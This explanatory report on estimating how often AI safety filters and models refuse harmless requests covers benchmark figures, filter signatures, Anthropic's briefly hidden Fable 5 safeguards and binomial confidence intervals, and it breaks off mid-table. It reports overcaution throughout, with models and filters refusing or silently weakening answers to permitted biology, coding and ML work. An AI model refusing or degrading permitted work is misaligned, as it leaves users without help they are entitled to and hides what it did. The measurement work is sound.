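# Estimating Overrefusal Rates in Safety Filters from Small, Costly Samples

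## What an overrefusal rate measures

A safety filter is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that an AI company runs alongside its main model. It checks users' requests or the model's answers, and can block them or pass them to another model. Companies use these filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. The filters also stop harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a lab result or a programmer's routine debugging. The main model can refuse harmless requests too. Both failures are called overrefusal, and an overrefusal rate measures how often they happen.

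The obvious way to measure a filter's overrefusal rate is to send it harmless requests and calculate the fraction it refuses. But outsiders cannot see the filter's rules or scores, pay for most queries, and often need an expert to decide whether a request is harmless. Their estimates therefore tend to be based on tens or hundreds of requests.

### Filters and trained refusals

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs filters on both the input and the output of Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these filters as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. They can stop a request before the model starts answering or cut off an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation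 with Fable models*, the input checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so an attachment can trip the filter even when the user's question is innocent.

Companies also train the main model to decline dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists this training and the classifiers as separate defences. Changing a trained refusal generally takes more training, whereas a company can retune or lift a filter without changing the model. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the filters lifted in some areas for a small group of approved users.

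The two layers can differ a lot in how strict they are. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published biology research. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of these tasks, and GPT-5.5 itself refused another 4%. The 4% doesn't measure how strict GPT-5.5 would be on its own, because the model never saw the requests the filter blocked.

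### Three rates from one table

A benign request is one that the filter's own policy allows. Suppose that someone who knows the policy perfectly sorts 1,000 requests by hand, with these (invented) results:

| | Filter blocks | Model refuses | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 18 | 9 | 873 | 900 |
| Not benign | 82 | 12 | 6 | 100 |
| All requests | 100 | 21 | 879 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of benign requests that the filter blocks:

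$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{18}{900} = 2\%$$

The overrefusal rate is the share of benign requests that either the filter or the model refuses:

$$\text{overrefusal rate} = \frac{18 + 9}{900} = 3\%$$

The flag rate is the share of all requests, benign or not, that the filter blocks:

$$\text{flag rate} = \frac{18 + 82}{1000} = 10\%$$

The flag rate depends on the share of requests that break the policy as well as on the filter. Suppose the same filter still blocks 2% of benign requests and 82% of violating ones, but only one request in 1,000 breaks the policy. The flag rate drops from 10% to about 2.1%, and the share of blocks that fall on benign requests rises from 18% to 96%. A filter can therefore have a 2% false positive rate even when nearly all of its blocks are mistakes.

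Real counts show a similar gap. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports 200 calls to each of several models, 100 with stand-ins for toxins and 100 with benign stand-ins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 of the 200 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89, which makes them look about equally strict. But Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the 100 benign items, while Opus 4.8 refused only 18. If 99% of the items had been benign, the same behaviour would have produced overall refusal rates of about 37% and 19%.

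Published work mostly divides by the number of benign requests alone, though the name of the rate varies. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) defines an "over-refusal rate" as the share of benign queries that draw a refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) computes its overrefusal figure from only the 250 safe prompts among the 450 in XSTest. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests a filter without a main model and reports a false positive rate, the share of benign prompts that the filter classifies as unsafe.

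### Four things to fix first

A figure such as "2%" means little without the filter's version and date, the target population, the unit, and a rule for what counts as a block.

Filters change quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic put a retrained cybersecurity filter on Fable 5 and acknowledged that it flagged harmless coding work more often. In August the company revised the biology filter, and in its own tests biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers a blocked request, fell by about 85%. According to Anthropic's help page, the update reached its own platform on August 6 and was to reach several partner clouds later, so customers using the same model on different platforms could have different filters. Filters can also vary by account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for its Opus models, mentions "account trust signals" as an input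 to the safeguards. OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on every request from an account that has recently sent many risky-looking ones. A tester who sends 300 virology questions in a row may therefore face a stricter filter by the end.

The target population is the set of requests that the estimated rate should describe, such as all of a product's traffic or the questions from one hospital's staff. At launch, Fable 5 fell back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, but Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. A biologist would therefore have encountered fallbacks much more often than an accountant.

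Those 95% are sessions, and a session can hold many requests. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being blocked, a session of 20 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one block. Real blocks are not independent, because the text that set off the filter stays in the conversation. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that a refused request will be refused again if they resubmit it to the same model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when developers switch on automatic fallback, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model. Suppose the filter blocks the third request in a conversation of ten, and the weaker model answers everything from there on. The filter blocked one of the ten requests (10%), or one of the three it checked (33%). The user lost the stronger model for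 eight of the ten requests (80%), and the only conversation had a block (100%). Each of these rates is defensible. For an agent working through a long task, the whole task may be the natural unit, since one refusal can make it fail.

A filter block is any intervention by the filter, whether an error, a refusal message, a fallback, or a hidden change to the answer, which is the hardest to detect. Fallbacks count even though the user still gets an answer. Without them, Fable 5's filter would look nearly harmless. Rate-limit errors don't count, and neither do delays for an extra check if the user then gets the full answer. The definition must also cover failed runs. Wintermute and colleagues got a scored verdict from 4,627 of 5,136 runs, and their refusal rates count runs with no usable output as not blocked. If the missing runs were spread evenly, a rate of 40% over all runs would be about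 44% over the scored ones.

### Benign by whose policy?

A vaccine researcher might ask Fable 5 how to grow a virus for a live vaccine. In its post, Anthropic gives live vaccines as an example of beneficial work that requires growing the dangerous pathogen. But Anthropic also writes that Fable 5 deliberately falls back when a request is "dual-use", meaning it could serve good or harmful ends, and includes virology in this category. A filter that blocks the researcher's request is applying this policy correctly, so the block is not a false positive and any complaint is with the policy.

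Counting legitimate questions blocked by policy separately from those blocked by filter error shows which problem is present, and the two have different remedies. The distinction can look like a convenient way for a company to excuse its mistakes, and the researcher is blocked either way. Suppose a vaccine laboratory sends 100 legitimate questions. The policy restricts 40 of them, and the filter blocks all 40 plus 3 of the other 60. The false positive rate is 3/60, or 5%, but the filter blocks 43% of the laboratory's legitimate questions. A more accurate classifier could unblock at most 3 questions. The other 40 need a narrower policy or special access for verified researchers.

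Narrowing the policy can even raise the false positive rate. Suppose the company now allows 20 of the 40 restricted questions, but the filter still blocks 10 of those 20. Total blocks fall from 43 to 33, while the false positive rate rises from 5% to 16% (13 of 80). Anthropic's August update rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter on them, so the 85% drop in fallbacks reflects both the policy change and any change in accuracy.

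Requests in what Anthropic calls the "safety margin" are harder to classify. The company sets its filters to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, so that fewer harmful ones slip through, and its usage varies on whether these blocks are errors. In its August post, Anthropic explicitly counts very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. In a document on the later Fable 5.1, it defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which might seem to exclude the margin. The August usage is better for measurement because the written rules determine which content is restricted, while the margin reflects the confidence required before the filter lets a request through. A request that the rules allow is therefore benign even when Anthropic has knowingly accepted that the filter will block it.

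Outsiders cannot apply even this definition exactly, because the detailed rules are not public. The help page says only that the filters catch "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so the filters block more than the policy prohibits, and the policy cannot substitute for the detailed rules.

Researchers therefore use stand-ins. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) labels a protein-design prompt benign if its target is a human protein with no biosecurity flags in a public database. Anyone can reproduce that rule, but the filter uses a different one. One of the benign prompts asks for a molecule that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein, and Anthropic's help page lists drug design and molecular design among the dual-use topics for Fable models. If Fable blocked that prompt, RefusalBench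 would record an overrefusal, but Anthropic could consider the block correct under its policy. Wintermute and colleagues avoid this problem by saying that their Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that refusals on them measure stringency, which each developer may set differently. Their refusal rates, which range from 7% to 74% across 16 set-ups, are best read as measures of stringency, not as error rates.

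### Why samples are small

Short questions are rarely too expensive to test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. A 500-token question with a 2,000-token answer therefore costs 8.4 cents, and a thousand of them cost $84. Agent tasks cost much more. A run that reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 costs $10 before any discount for repeated text. Wintermute and colleagues ran 107 tasks three times each for every set-up, which would cost $3,210 per set-up at that price. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives a spending cap of $500 a month for its Start tier, enough for 50 such runs.

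The same page lists 100,000 output tokens a minute as the lowest standard limit for Fable models, which is enough for about 50 answers of 2,000 tokens. That is plenty for short questions, though new accounts may start with a lower limit. Blocked requests count against the limits, and Anthropic charges for the input of a blocked biology request even when no answer comes back.

Testing also puts the tester's account at risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, organisations that repeatedly sent high-risk requests to GPT-5 received an error and a warning email, then lost access if the requests continued, usually past seven days. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings to thresholds across a customer's whole API account. An overrefusal test needs harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and these are also the prompts most likely to trigger such systems by mistake.

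In specialist fields, the largest cost is probably expert time. Fourteen experts wrote the 107 tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, with internal peer review and a published reference for every Routine task. Even if experts only label existing requests, a thousand labels at 15 minutes each and $100 an hour cost $25,000, about 300 times the price of the short queries.

### From a count to a rate

Even a low overrefusal rate can affect many requests, and a small sample can easily miss it. If a company's filter has a false positive rate of 0.5% and handles 10 million benign requests a day, it blocks 50,000 of them. A tester who sends that filter 200 benign requests should expect one block, and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

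That 37% comes from the binomial model, the standard model for such counts. It assumes that the tester draws requests at random from the target population, that each has the same chance of being blocked, and that one result does not affect another. Under these assumptions, it gives the probability of every possible count. With a true rate of 2% and 200 requests, the expected number of blocks is four. But about one sample in five would have either at most one block, which suggests a rate of 0.5% or less, or at least seven, which suggests 3.5% or more.

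A confidence interval expresses this scatter as a range around the estimate. If testers drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that the true rate lies inside any one computed interval.

Coverage is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true rate, and it can differ from the stated 95%. The number of blocks is a whole number, so a small sample allows only a few possible estimates, and some common formulas then have coverage well below 95% when the true rate is near zero. Coverage also drops when the assumptions fail, for instance when a tester sends one prompt five times and counts five independent results. An interval describes only the population the sample came from, so one based on 200 biology exam questions can be sound for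 exam questions but far off for questions asked in a hospital.

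## Telling a filter's block from other refusals

Someone who runs both the filter and the model can easily tell which one caused a refusal. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) put a filter called Jev in front of a small open model and recorded one of four outcomes for each of 970 prompts: the model answered, the model refused, Jev blocked the prompt, or Jev blocked the answer. An outside tester sees only the response and any metadata the company attaches, and must infer from them which part of the system refused.

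### What a response reveals

| What the tester sees | How surely it points to the filter |
|---|---|
| A machine-readable refusal code | Almost certain, unless the company has suspended the account |
| A fixed message from the provider | Very likely, if the wording is distinctive |
| A labelled switch to another model | Likely, though account restrictions can look the same |
| A refusal in the model's own words | Points to the model instead |
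| An empty answer | Unclear |
| An answer that is silently worse | A single response is no evidence either way |

When a filter stops a request to Anthropic's API, the response carries the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic attributes this stop reason to its safety classifiers, but its page on its toolkit for building agents describes it as a way to detect when "the model declines a request". That wording is probably loose, but outsiders can't check that a refusal the model learned in training never produces the same stop reason.

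Test software can miss these blocks. Anthropic returns them with HTTP status 200, which normally means success, so a script that counts errors would find none. A block can also arrive after the model has written part of its answer, and a script that reads only the text would record an answer. In an example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), the filter in Microsoft's Azure service instead rejected a prompt with HTTP status 400, an error. A script that discards failed requests would leave such blocks out of the count.

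The category matters too, because the tester's own template can set off a filter. Anthropic has a category for requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and a "reasoning" field in the requested output format is a common trigger. If a tester wrapped 100 biology questions in such a template and got 30 blocks, all 30 would look like blocks on biology unless the tester checked the categories.

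OpenAI's code for cybersecurity blocks, "cyber_policy", is harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can return it for a single suspicious request from an organisation whose data it does not retain. But it also returns the code after temporarily revoking access to the model because of too much suspicious activity. While access is revoked, even a request unrelated to cybersecurity would get the same error.

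A fixed message identifies a block nearly as well as a code does, as long as its wording stays the same. If the company rewrites the message, a script that searches for the old text will miss blocks, and the measured rate will fall even if the filter hasn't changed. Uniform wording is weaker evidence of a filter when its source is undocumented. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's strict refusals fell almost entirely under one reason code, and took this as a sign that they came from a few standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. That seems plausible, but a model can also learn stock phrases in training.

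Users can miss a fallback unless they check which model responded. OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2 before all of its products showed a notice. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user describes noticing in February that the model had become slower and felt different, then turning on logging and finding GPT-5.2 named in the responses.

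Some switches don't result from a check on the request itself. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes account-level checks, which the company planned to replace in most cases with checks on single requests. In a forum thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, another user reports being stuck on a smaller model after a warning that someone else might be using the account. A tester should count a switch as a filter block only if the record ties it to that request. Anthropic's API provides this link by marking the point of handover and giving the category that triggered it.

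A refusal in the model's own words normally means that the filter let the request through and the model declined it. If automatic fallback is on, however, the weaker model may have written the refusal. Testers often find these refusals by searching for phrases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, checks the first 20 characters of a response for wording such as "I cannot". These searches are also error-prone, as a later section explains.

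There is no agreed way to count empty answers. *UniSAFE* treats them as refusals by the system, *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* treats them as non-answers, and Wintermute and colleagues count runs with no usable output as not blocked. An empty answer with a refusal code is a block. One without a code could equally come from a crash or an agent that ran out of turns, so it is safest to report such cases separately.

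### The split in BioSecBench-Refusal

BioSecBench-Refusal, from July 2026, applies this sorting on a large scale. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 pairs of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Eight pairs used Claude models, four used GPT models, two used Grok and two used Gemini. Each pair attempted all 107 tasks three times. The tasks include the Routine tasks and 46 "Red-Team" tasks, which are fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data.

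A program first searched the raw record of each run for the provider's signature of a filter block, which the paper calls an "API refusal". For Anthropic this was the "refusal" stop reason, for OpenAI the phrase "limited access to this content for safety reasons", and for xAI, which makes Grok, "Content violates usage guidelines". A second model then read the runs that had got past the filter and judged whether the agent itself had declined, which the paper calls a "model refusal". The paper lists no signature for Google, so its split between the two kinds is harder to check for the Gemini models.

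For most pairs, API refusals outnumbered model refusals. On Routine tasks, the filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's runs and the model refused another 4%. Without the filter, the model's refusal rate would be between 4%, if it would have answered everything the filter blocked, and 44%, if it would have refused all of it. The model refused about 7% of the runs that the filter did not block, but those runs lacked whatever triggered the filter, so the model may also have been less likely to refuse them than the blocked runs.

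A second experiment suggests that the split is real. The researchers gave agents the same tasks but asked them to judge whether each task should be accepted, instead of performing it. With GPT-5.5 in a harness called PI, the filter again blocked 40% of Routine tasks, while the model's own refusals rose sharply to 20%. We would expect this if the filter reacts to the language of the task and the model reacts to what it has been asked to decide.

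The paper also suggests that the filters react mainly to surface language. Across the 16 pairs, refusal rates on Routine and Red-Team tasks rose and fell together (correlation 0.91), and nearly every pair refused the Routine tasks more often. The Routine tasks contained more alarming words, while the danger in the Red-Team tasks was hidden in data files. This is good evidence about these tasks but weaker evidence about ordinary biology questions, which seldom come with a protein structure file.

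### The invisible safeguards on Fable 5

Everything so far depends on the company leaving some sign that it intervened. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one set of safeguards left none. These safeguards applied to requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. For cybersecurity and biology requests, Fable 5 openly fell back to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, Anthropic's 319-page report on the model's safety tests, which says of the frontier development safeguards that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

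Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The system card listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model reads it, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs), and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also quotes Anthropic as expecting "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the limit on developing frontier models.

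Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have a much larger share of their own requests affected. The share would be about 30% if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they were heavy users and sent 1%. Anthropic did not publish how much of the traffic came from these organisations, so the share can't be calculated.

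The company gave separate reasons for having the restriction and for hiding it. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes a concern about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. To explain the secrecy, the company said in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them. Invisible ones could be narrower, and so could ship quickly "with very few false positives". Outsiders could not check the claim about false positives, since a user who received one would not have known it.

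*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the post that drew attention to the passage, makes the objection that matters most for measurement. Ready trains small models for a travel app, and the system card drew no clear line between such work and frontier development. If Claude gave bad advice on that work, a user could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden restriction was active.

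Other critics objected to the policy as a whole. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, an objection that making the safeguards visible would not address.

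Anthropic dropped the secrecy on June 10. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason. The company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The restriction stayed and now has its own refusal category, "frontier_llm", which as of September Anthropic lists among those with low volumes of false positives. A tester can try to check this by sending benign machine-learning requests and counting the refusals that return that code.

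### Looking for a worse answer

Under the June 9 design, counting refusals would have failed at any sample size because weakened responses counted as answered. Even if the safeguards had weakened every response to a tester's requests about training infrastructure, the measured refusal rate would have been zero. Partial answers cause a milder version of this problem. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 models partly complied with dual-use requests, which does not show up in a simple count of refusals.

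The alternative is to compare the quality of answers with and without the suspected intervention, on tasks with checkable results. Let $p_1$ be the success rate without the intervention and $p_2$ the success rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed on each side is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

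Suppose that the model normally solves 80% of tasks, and that a hidden safeguard cuts this to 60% on the requests it affects. The sample size then depends on how many of the test requests it affects:

| Share of test requests affected | Observed success rate | Tasks needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | about 80 |
| 50% | 70% | about 290 |
| 10% | 78% | about 6,500 |
| 0.03% | 79.994% | about 700 million |

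A test on random traffic is therefore impractical, but one aimed at the right topic is feasible. The test in the second row needs 580 runs in total, which would cost about $5,800 at the $10 per agent run estimated earlier. The tester must also guess the topic correctly, and detecting a safeguard that lowers the model's performance by 5 points instead of 20 would take far larger samples.

Anthropic's own results show how imprecise the method is. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5's extra filters sent 20.9% of its trials to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 made five attempts at each task, or 445 trials. If Fable 5 did the same, its filters intervened in 93 of them. The difference in scores is 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 4.5 points either way, so the scores alone are consistent with the filters having no effect. This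 margin treats every trial as independent, although both models attempted the same tasks. The next section covers methods for such paired results. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself, which helps explain why the scores differed so little even though it replaced Fable 5 in a fifth of trials.

Pass-or-fail scoring discards most of the information in an answer, and statistical tests on the text itself can do much better. Several research groups have built such tests to catch providers that sell access to one model and secretly serve another. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detects when a provider substitutes another model in 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests rather than the thousands in the table above. It calculates how probable each response would be under the advertised model, which takes a few minutes of computing on a local copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based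 Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise compares the API with a reference model that the tester can fully access.

That requirement rules out Fable 5, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are not public. Even if a reference copy were available, a difference in the text would not show that a safety filter was the cause. Providers make many legitimate changes to how they run a model, and *API-TAIL* has to allow for them to avoid false alarms. Randomly mixing outputs from two models weakens the signal further, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out. Quality comparisons can show that something has changed, and sometimes by how much, but the company usually has to disclose that a safeguard was the cause, as it did in June.

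### A control without the filter

Even when blocks are visible, counting them does not show how much difference the filter makes. To measure that, the tester can send the same prompts to a comparable model without the filter, ideally one with the same weights, system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), tools and settings.

Suppose a test has 100 benign prompts. In the filtered product, the filter blocks 12, and the model refuses 3 and answers 85. Without the filter, the same model refuses 5 and answers 95. The filter's false positive rate is 12%, but removing the filter would gain users only 10 answers, because the model would have refused 2 of the 12 blocked prompts anyway. Now suppose the tester can't access the unfiltered version and compares the product with a different model instead, which refuses only 1 of the 100. The gap in answer rates grows from 10 points to 14,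 and the extra 4 points come from differences in training rather than from the filter.

The ideal control for Fable 5 would be Mythos 5, but few outsiders can use it. In Anthropic's own comparisons of the two, the filter's apparent effect depends heavily on the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%, a far smaller gap than on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic did not report a separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, which involves rebuilding a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity filter blocks that kind of task. The published pairs of scores therefore understate the filter's effect on programmers as a whole.

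The substitutes are all imperfect. An older model from the same company has similar training but usually still has some filters. For biology, Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, while Opus 5 has safeguards like those on the older Opus 4.8. Comparing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 would therefore measure the combined effect of replacing a looser filter with a stricter one and any other changes between the models. An open model run on the tester's own computer has no provider's filter, and *UniSAFE* found no sign of working filters in any of the open models it tested. But an open model's training may differ greatly from that of the filtered model.

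Comparisons across companies have the same weakness on a larger scale. Weidener and colleagues found a gap of 94.5 percentage points between the most and least strict models on identical prompts, and traced it largely to one provider, Anthropic. They attribute the gap to the whole route by which users reach the model, and do not claim to have located it in the weights. This caution is justified because the filter, the training and the provider's hidden instructions can all differ between models even when the prompts are the same.

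Someone also has to check the prompt against the filter's policy, because the control's response doesn't prove whether the prompt is benign. If an unfiltered model answers a question about growing a virus, the question may be harmless, or the model may answer harmful questions too. If the control refuses, the filter may still have been wrong to block the prompt.

If a tester runs the filtered model on Monday and the control on Friday, any change during the week becomes part of the measured difference. Alternating between the two in random order avoids this. Running each prompt more than once on both also helps, since Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals varied from one run to the next.

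### Different accounts, dates and conversations

Two careful testers can get different rates from the same product because the filter may treat them differently. Anthropic uses account trust signals and gives special access through verification programmes for security work and for life-science organisations. OpenAI has a similar programme for cybersecurity. A verified laboratory may therefore see few blocks on questions that a new account cannot get answered. OpenAI also applies different cybersecurity safeguards in its API and in Codex, its coding product, so a rate measured in one does not apply to the other.

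An account's status can also change during the test. OpenAI can penalise a whole organisation for repeated suspicious activity if the organisation does not give its users separate identifiers. A tester who has sent only harmless questions could then lose access because of a colleague's security work. If the last 60 of 300 requests all return the same error, the most likely explanation is a suspension, and counting them as 60 separate false positives would be a serious mistake.

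The filter can also change partway through a test. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity systems as "still being calibrated", and Fable 5's safeguards on AI development were invisible at launch but became visible within days, while the model name stayed the same. Someone who sent 200 requests on June 9 and another 200 two weeks later would have measured two different systems, so the average of the two rates would not describe either system.

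One cheap check is to send the same group of prompts at the start and end of the test. If the filter blocks 2 of 20 prompts at the start and 9 of the same 20 at the end, the change is hard to attribute to chance, and the tester should not pool the results. The check does not show whether the company retuned the filter for everyone or became more suspicious of this account. If several ordinary customers run the same prompts on their own accounts on the same day, a change that appears on every account probably comes from the filter.

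Conversation history is easier to control. A refused message left in a conversation leads to further refusals, as Anthropic warned developers in 2025. Someone who asks 50 questions in one chat may therefore be measuring the effect of the first block repeatedly. Each prompt needs a new conversation, without stored memory or unrelated files, unless the target population consists of long conversations.

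For about an hour after an automatic fallback, Anthropic's API stores which model served the conversation, and it identifies the conversation by its content. A tester who repeats an identical prompt within that hour may therefore get the earlier decision again. These later responses lack the usual marker of a handover because no model declined the repeated prompt, and only the record of attempts shows that the weaker model was tried first. Fallback is off by default on the API, and while it is off, each block returns a plain refusal code.

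## Binomial intervals for small samples

If a filter blocks 3 of 60 benign requests, the estimated overrefusal rate is 5%, but a true rate of 2% or 10% could plausibly have produced the same count. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. The Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals define "reasonably well" differently, and the choice among them matters most when blocks are rare. All three use the binomial model, so they assume a random sample of independent requests.

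### Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson

Let $x$ be the number of requests blocked out of $n$, $p$ the true rate and $\hat p = x/n$ the estimate. Each request scores 1 if the filter blocks it and 0 if not, and this score has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, so the standard deviation of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. By the central limit theorem, $\hat p$ is approximately normal when $n$ is large, so it lands within 1.96 standard deviations of $p$ about 95% of the time.

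The true rate is unknown, and so is this standard deviation. The Wald interval gets around the problem by putting the estimate in place of the true rate:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 3 blocks in 60, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and the Wald interval runs from -0.5% to 10.5%. A negative rate is impossible, but the upper end is the bigger problem. A sample that happens to contain few blocks underestimates both the rate and the scatter, so the interval is too low and too narrow. With 0 blocks in 50, the interval has zero width, as if the tester had proved that the filter never blocks a benign request. A filter that blocks 5% of benign requests would produce that sample about 8% of the time. The Wald formula guarantees 95% coverage only in the limit of very large samples, not for any particular $n$.

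Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal curve but drops the substitution. It tests every candidate rate $p$ using the standard deviation that $p$ itself implies, and keeps those for which

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Multiplying out gives a quadratic inequality in $p$:

$$(n+z^2)\,p^2 - (2n\hat p + z^2)\,p + n\hat p^2 \le 0$$

The two roots are the ends of the interval:

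$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The Wilson interval is centred on the rate the tester would get after adding about two blocks and two answers to the sample. For 3 in 60, the centre is 7.7% and the interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7%. With no blocks, the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 7.1% for 50 requests. The interval never has zero width or extends below 0% or above 100%. Because it uses a normal approximation, its coverage is close to 95% on average but can be lower at particular rates.

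Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an interval in 1934 that avoids the normal curve and uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one would have that probability:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

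With 0 blocks in 50, the first equation becomes $(1-p_U)^{50} = 0.025$, so the upper limit $p_U$ is 7.1%, and the lower limit is 0%. For 3 blocks in 60, the equations need a numerical solution, which gives limits of 1.0% and 13.9%.

| Sample | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 blocks in 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 3 blocks in 60 | -0.5% to 10.5% | 1.7% to 13.7% | 1.0% to 13.9% |

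Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate and sample size, as long as the binomial model holds. The upper end of the interval falls below the true rate only when the observed count is so low that the probability of a count that low or lower is less than 2.5%. The same argument applies to the lower end, so the interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time.

Wilson and Clopper-Pearson take no more effort than Wald in practice. SciPy, a free Python library, computes both in one line.

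### No blocks at all

Many small tests of a lenient filter will end with no blocks, and the tester then wants to know how high the rate could still be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no block in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is called the rule of three. After $n$ requests without a block, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$. For 50 requests, the rule gives an upper bound of 6%, and the exact bound is 5.8%.

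The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both gave an upper bound of 7.1% for the same sample, higher than the rule of three, because they are two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side. The two-sided version of the rule is about $3.7/n$.

Both bounds are valid, but the tester has to choose between them before seeing the data. Someone who plans a two-sided interval and switches to the rule of three because no blocks appeared can miss the true rate up to 7.5% of the time, with the true rate above the interval up to 5% of the time and below it up to 2.5%. A one-sided bound suits a claim such as "this filter blocks fewer than 1% of benign requests". An estimate that might be too high or too low needs a two-sided interval.

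Under the same rule, a tester who sees no blocks in 200 requests can claim only that the overrefusal rate is below 1.5%.

### Choosing the sample size

Solving the same equation for sample size gives the number of requests needed to show that a rate is below some threshold if the filter blocks none of them. The costs below use the first section's figures of 8.4 cents for a short question, $10 for an agent run and $25 for an expert's label.

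| To show that the rate is below | Requests, with no block | Short questions | Agent runs | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
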